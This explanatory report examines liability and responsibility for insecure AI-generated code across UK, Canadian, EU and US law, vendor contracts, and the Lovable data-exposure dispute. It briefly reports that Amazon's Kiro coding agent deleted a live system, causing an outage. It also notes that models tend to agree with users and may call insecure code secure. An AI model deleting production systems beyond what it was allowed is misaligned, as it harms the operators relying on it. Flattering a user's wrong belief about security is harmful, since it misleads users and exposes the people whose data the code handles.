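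Those last measures deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about responsibility, because they don't require anybody to find the flaw. If the clinic's booking program can't contact unknown addresses, an attacker who gets in will have more trouble sending patient records out. A hosting company or tool maker can set such limits for thousands of customers who have never heard of SQL injection. But the limits wouldn't stop a receptionist from opening the wrong file, because the program is supposed to show files to receptionists.

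The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* quotes the NCSC's admission that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to make vibe coding safer. The agency also expects some organisations to stop renting software from specialist companies and have an AI build their own "bespoke enough" version. The vendor of rented software normally handles updates and much of the security, so a business that builds its own replacement takes on that work, often without noticing. AI coding could therefore move the burden towards small organisations even if no government changes its policy, which is the opposite of what the 2023 US strategy intended.

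Britain's next planned measure concerned buyers more than makers. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) announced a voluntary pledge under which major organisations would make cybersecurity a board responsibility and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. Large customers can put significant pressure on suppliers this way, but a certificate for a company's general security precautions is little evidence of the quality of the code its AI writes.

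The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026) tells users that "you remain responsible for directing the work and validating the results". It recommends more review and testing as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data needs less of both than a login system. It also advises asking neutral questions, because models tend to agree with the user. A model asked "this is secure, isn't it?" may say yes even when the code is insecure.

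This is sensible advice for a company with programmers. The Canadian agency acknowledges that vibe coding lets people with little experience build software, and that writing secure code still takes technical expertise. Telling inexperienced users they are responsible doesn't give them that expertise.

Industry guidance also begins with users' responsibilities. In a July 2026 guide, the Center for Internet Security and SAFECode, two nonprofit groups, recommended that AI-written code get the same review as human-written code.

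### Who is the manufacturer under EU law?

The European Union adopted a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2024. The Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark.

If a firm has Claude write booking software and sells it to clinics under the firm's name, the manufacturer is the firm, not Anthropic, even if Claude wrote every line. Kemper, writing in Lawfare, expects vibe-coded software to end up in widely distributed applications, and points to the Act as a possible legal check because it requires manufacturers to follow secure-by-design principles. That requirement falls on the firm that sells the software, which is roughly where responsibility lay before AI.

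A coding tool can itself be a product under the Act. The Act covers a code editor that programmers install on their computers, along with the maker's online services that the editor needs to work. Coverage is less clear for a coding service that runs entirely in a web browser, since the Act generally leaves stand-alone cloud services to other EU rules. Where the Act does apply, the tool maker must keep the tool itself secure, for instance by not selling it with known exploitable vulnerabilities and by providing security updates. None of the Act's listed requirements clearly covers the code that the tool writes for someone else's product. The EU has therefore kept the same distinction as CISA and NIST, but made it legally binding.

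The Act might still influence model developers indirectly. Manufacturers must take care that third-party components don't make their products insecure. It isn't settled whether a few hundred generated lines count as such a component, but a manufacturer facing a fine has good reason to ask its AI supplier for flaw rates and test results. A large manufacturer may get them, though the ten-person firm probably won't have the bargaining power.

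Only some of these duties apply so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, including secure design, start on 11 December 2027. In December 2026 the booking firm must therefore tell the authorities if attackers are exploiting a flaw in its AI-written code, but the Act doesn't yet require the firm to prevent such flaws.

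The later duties include a risk assessment and technical documentation, and for most products the manufacturer can judge its own compliance. Kemper warns that AI can generate compliance paperwork too. A firm could then sell a program without any employee having read its code or its security file. Regulators can demand the documents and test the product, but for most software they would do so only after it was on sale.

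The Act also leaves a gap because it applies only to products that somebody supplies in the course of business. If a shopkeeper has an AI build a stock-keeping tool and uses it only in the shop, the shopkeeper supplies nothing, so nobody has a manufacturer's duties for the tool. If the tool also stores customers' names and addresses, EU data protection law requires the shopkeeper to keep them secure.

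## Who pays when insecure AI-generated code causes harm?

After a data leak, the people affected usually want compensation, and whoever pays them will try to recover the cost from a supplier. If patients' records leak from a medical booking firm's AI-written software, the patients have no contract with the AI company, so they have to rely on negligence, product liability or data protection law. The booking firm does have a contract with the AI company, and most of what it can recover depends on that contract.

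### What AI companies promise their customers

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and Replit, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents separately, sorted the clauses by subject, such as who owns the output and who is liable for it, and discussed doubtful clauses until they agreed.

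All nine providers let users treat the code as their own and hold them responsible for checking it and for what happens when they use it. Replit's terms also require users to cover any loss the company suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's terms require users to cover fewer kinds of claims, including those over illegal use and over content the user submitted. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater.

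Treude calls these findings preliminary, and the sample mixes consumer and business terms. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts, which outsiders rarely see. But the current terms a small business accepts online fit the same pattern.

Business customers get one extra protection, against copyright and similar claims. If another software company sues the booking firm because Claude reproduced that company's code, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commit Anthropic to defend the firm and pay the damages, without its usual liability cap. Exceptions include claims that arise because the firm modified the code or combined it with other technology, as programmers routinely do. Anthropic makes no such promise if patients sue because Claude left out an access check. It supplies the code "as is", makes the customer responsible for evaluating it, excludes liability for indirect losses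 and caps liability for other losses at the previous 12 months' fees.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also limit the promise about output to intellectual property claims. The code generation section warns customers about open-source licences but doesn't mention security. The section on agentic features makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for overseeing them properly.

AI companies may cover copyright claims but not security claims because the risks differ. A developer chose the training data and probably expects few copyright suits from any one customer. But if a model repeatedly writes the same security flaw, the developer could face thousands of claims at once, from businesses whose other precautions it knows nothing about. The law firm Honigman reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded AI losses in 2025 and 2026, and asks what a supplier's indemnity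 is worth without insurance behind it.

Tool makers pass on the risk in much the same way. In its *Master Services Agreement*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, disclaims all liability for the results of accepting its output or failing to review it. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer "solely responsible" for reviewing AI output and cap the company's liability at 12 months' payments. For a shopkeeper paying $25 a month, the cap is $300, so if a leak costs the shop $50,000, Lovable's terms leave it with at least $49,700 of the loss.

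This arrangement is harder to justify when one company generates, publishes and hosts a web application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Sites. Even so, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) make the user solely responsible for the site, including its login features, and require the user to cover OpenAI's losses if visitors bring claims. The terms also forbid any site that poses "a security vulnerability" to its visitors, so a user who publishes a flaw that ChatGPT wrote has arguably broken the contract.

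Treude thinks such terms made sense when AI was a sophisticated autocomplete and a programmer read each suggestion. But they also treat an agent's work as the user's own act, however little of it the user saw. Treude suggests recording who started, approved and deployed each change, and what the agent did, so that people don't have to reconstruct who was responsible after a failure.

In *Agent Liability and Insurance* (2026), Daniel Vaughan answers the question of who pays with "probably you". He describes how Amazon was using its own coding agent, Kiro, when the agent deleted a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon's usual two-person approval rule didn't extend to agents, and the company called the incident "user error".

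### The dispute over Lovable's access rules

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, examined a Lovable-built website that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users by changing one database request.

Lovable's apps ran mainly in the visitor's browser and sent requests straight to a database hosted by a company called Supabase. The browser held a key that anyone could copy. This is normal for Supabase, because row-level security, a set of database rules about who may see which records, is supposed to protect the data. A typical rule lets visitors read a row only if it carries their own user ID. Without such rules, a visitor can read the whole table by changing a request for one record.

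Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase and found that 170, or 10.3%, exposed data. Some also exposed keys to paid services, which an attacker could use at the owner's expense. The scan covered only home pages, so it may have missed problems behind a login. The showcase wasn't a random sample, so the 10.3% may not hold for Lovable apps in general.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) gives the timeline. Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received the report. On 14 April another engineer publicly showed that the flaw exposed people's debts and home addresses. Ten days later Lovable released a security scanner, but it checked only whether an app had any access rules, not whether they were correct. Palmer published the vulnerability on 29 May.

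The official entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks the vulnerability as disputed and gives Lovable's reason, that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". An earlier copy of the record, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), doesn't have this note. Both that copy and a later one, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) from the Spanish agency INCIBE, rate the severity at 9.3 out of 10. This technical score doesn't settle Lovable's objection, which is about who was responsible for the flaw.

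Lovable had a point about the content of the access rules, since only the customer knows who should see what. But a tool can check whether an app has any rules and refuse to publish it if it has none. A bad rule can still get through. SC Media describes another Lovable-hosted app whose login check blocked legitimate users and let strangers in.

In April 2025, Lovable told customers that apps built with its tool were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while recommending a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, considers this mixed message a worse mistake than the vulnerability. Albergotti argues that liability for security has always fallen on online services rather than on the tools used to build them. In the same article, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, takes the opposite view: "We can't expect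 novice developers to audit low-level security configs."

Masad was criticising a rival, but the problem extended beyond that company. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access found more than 5,000 exposed apps built with tools such as Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, according to OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026). Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that one app revealed conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children.

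Lovable's defence is weaker for flaws in its own platform. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a flaw that stayed open for 48 days after the company closed a researcher's report. No customer could have prevented the exposure by reviewing their app.

### What could the people whose data leaked claim?

In the United States, somebody whose home address leaked from one of these apps could try to sue the app's maker, the developer of the underlying model, or Lovable. Lovable's disclaimers wouldn't normally bind someone who never accepted its terms, but that person would face other obstacles.

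Under the economic loss rule, people in many states generally can't sue for negligence over a financial loss that doesn't come from an injury or property damage. The details vary, and some courts have allowed data breach claims anyway. Federal courts also require concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm isn't enough by itself to claim damages. This makes it harder for people to sue over leaked data that hasn't yet been used to defraud them.

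Product liability might help the claimant, who wouldn't always have to prove carelessness, but it applies only to products. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information. That may be changing, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. A coding tool that millions of people use looks quite like a product, but the program that leaked the data looks more like custom work, because the tool wrote it for one shop.

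The cause may be the hardest thing to prove. The rule could be missing because of the model, Lovable's instructions to the model, or a setting the customer changed. The companies hold most of the records that would show which. Each defendant could also blame the attacker, or the customer who published the app without checking it.

The app's maker is the easiest party to sue because they chose to collect the data and put the app online, but they may have no money. California lets residents claim statutory damages of roughly $100 to $800 each after certain breaches caused by poor security. The law covers only businesses above certain size thresholds, which excludes most hobbyists and small shops.

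A customer of Lovable might have a better case against the company than a stranger, despite the contract. Consumer protection law restricts misleading advertising, and "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" is a fairly specific claim for people who can't test it. The customer would still have to show that they relied on that claim, and Lovable could point to its advice about human review.

### Can a company blame the AI?

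California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, the law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law helps plaintiffs because neither the booking firm nor Anthropic can escape the patients' claims by saying that Claude wrote the access check on its own. The patients must still prove every other part of their claims. The law doesn't declare software a product, lift the economic loss rule, or create a new right to compensation.

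AB 316 also lets the defendants dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else, but it has no rule for dividing the fault. Suppose a jury puts the patients' losses at $100,000 and finds the firm 70% at fault and Anthropic 30%. If each pays only its own share, the firm owes $70,000 and Anthropic owes $30,000.

Foreseeability could matter a great deal. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that courts may struggle with this idea when autonomous systems behave unpredictably. The difficulty is smaller for common coding flaws. Nobody can predict which program will contain a cross-site scripting flaw, but after Veracode's tests, developers have reason to expect that some will.

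In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which could go further by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue their developers under federal law. If it doesn't pass before a new Congress takes over in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. It covers software that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

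The directive covers fewer losses than its reputation might suggest. Only individuals can claim, and for most data leaks they will need another law.

| What a flaw in the booking software does | Can anybody claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Mixes up two patients' records, so one gets the wrong drug and falls ill | Yes, the patient |
| Lets an attacker destroy a patient's personal files | Yes, if the patient suffers a loss, such as the cost of recovering them |
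| Exposes patients' records | Not for the leak alone |
| Stops a clinic taking bookings for a week | No, because the clinic is a business and the loss is purely financial |

People whose data leaks can instead claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for distress as well as financial loss. They would mainly claim against the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Sites make the user the controller. But a company that hosts an app's data for somebody else has its own security duties under the GDPR, and its terms of service can't remove them.

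The Product Liability Directive, like the Cyber Resilience Act, treats the firm that sells the booking software as its manufacturer. The directive also lets an injured patient sue the maker of a defective component if the manufacturer chose to build it in. If the booking software calls Claude whenever a patient asks a question, Claude looks like a component. If Claude only wrote the code months earlier, its status is much less clear. The directive's preamble says that source code alone isn't a product, and the firm sold the finished program without the model inside it. Courts will have to decide whether the model developer made a component or supplied a tool.

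The directive does make claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. This could help claimants get records of prompts and model versions, which they would otherwise struggle to obtain. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

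Patients will sue under the national laws that put the directive into effect, since a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Member states have until 9 December to pass those laws, and a country that misses the deadline could leave its residents under the older rules for a while. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

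### Should model developers be liable?

The 2023 US strategy called for liability for software makers that fail to take reasonable precautions, but left open what counts as reasonable. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (2025), Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley, proposes a test based on results. The software's developer should be liable for a flaw if it belongs to a well-known class and the developer could have used a reasonably available technique that effectively eliminates the whole class. Dempsey would start with software for government and critical infrastructure.

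Dempsey prefers this to rules about how companies develop software, because a company can follow every required process and still ship the same flaws. Some of the remedies have worked well in practice. Google added 1.5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, to Android 13 and found no memory-safety flaws in them. It also redesigned its programming interfaces to reject untrusted text in a database query, which nearly eliminated SQL injection in software built on them.

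Dempsey's test was meant for sellers of ordinary software, and it is simple to apply to them. If the booking firm sells a program with an SQL injection flaw, it is liable, whether a person or an AI wrote the flawed code.

Whether a model developer is liable depends on how strictly "eliminates" is read in Dempsey's proposal. Fine-tuning removed SQL injection in Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues' experiment, but training can't guarantee that a model will use the safe pattern every time. A strict reading would therefore excuse the developer. A looser reading would make the developer liable for not using an inexpensive method that prevents most cases, which seems closer to the proposal's purpose.

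Tool makers fit the test better because they can choose the framework and database the model works with. If the framework rejects unsafe queries, it doesn't matter much that the model sometimes writes one. Lovable could have set its apps' databases to refuse every request until somebody wrote an access rule. That would have eliminated missing rules but not wrong ones, so under this test Lovable would be liable for the former and probably not for the latter.

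In other cases, the user has ruled out the fix or is the only one who can supply it. A programmer who asks for C, as the CSET researchers did, has ruled out memory-safe languages. No general technique can determine whether a clinic's receptionist should see the doctor's notes, so the user has to specify that.

This last example supports the most common objection to developer liability, that developers don't control what people do with their models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made that argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI. Li thought it unfair to hold the original developer responsible for uses it couldn't predict. The objection is strong for harms that depend on an unusual use or on a customer's private rules, but much weaker for a cross-site scripting flaw in an ordinary web page, because building web pages is one of the most predictable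 uses of a coding model.

Li also worried about open models. A company that publishes a model's weights can't add a scanner to other people's copies or withdraw a bad version, and it may earn nothing from them. Liability could make such a company stop publishing, while OpenAI or Google could afford the lawyers. Lawmakers can reduce this risk with exemptions, such as the EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software. The directive also lets a small firm that supplies software components agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't pass the cost of a claim on to it. But exempting the model developer can leave the injured person with only the shopkeeper to sue.

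Users might also check less if they expect the developer to pay. The economist Steven Shavell described the general problem in 1980. If one party pays for every accident regardless of what the other did, the other has little financial reason to be careful. This is a good argument against making developers pay for everything, but a weak one against making them pay a share, since a user who skipped an obvious check would still owe the rest. Current contracts create the reverse problem, because a developer whose liability is capped at a year's fees has little to lose, apart from customers, when its model writes the same flaw again.
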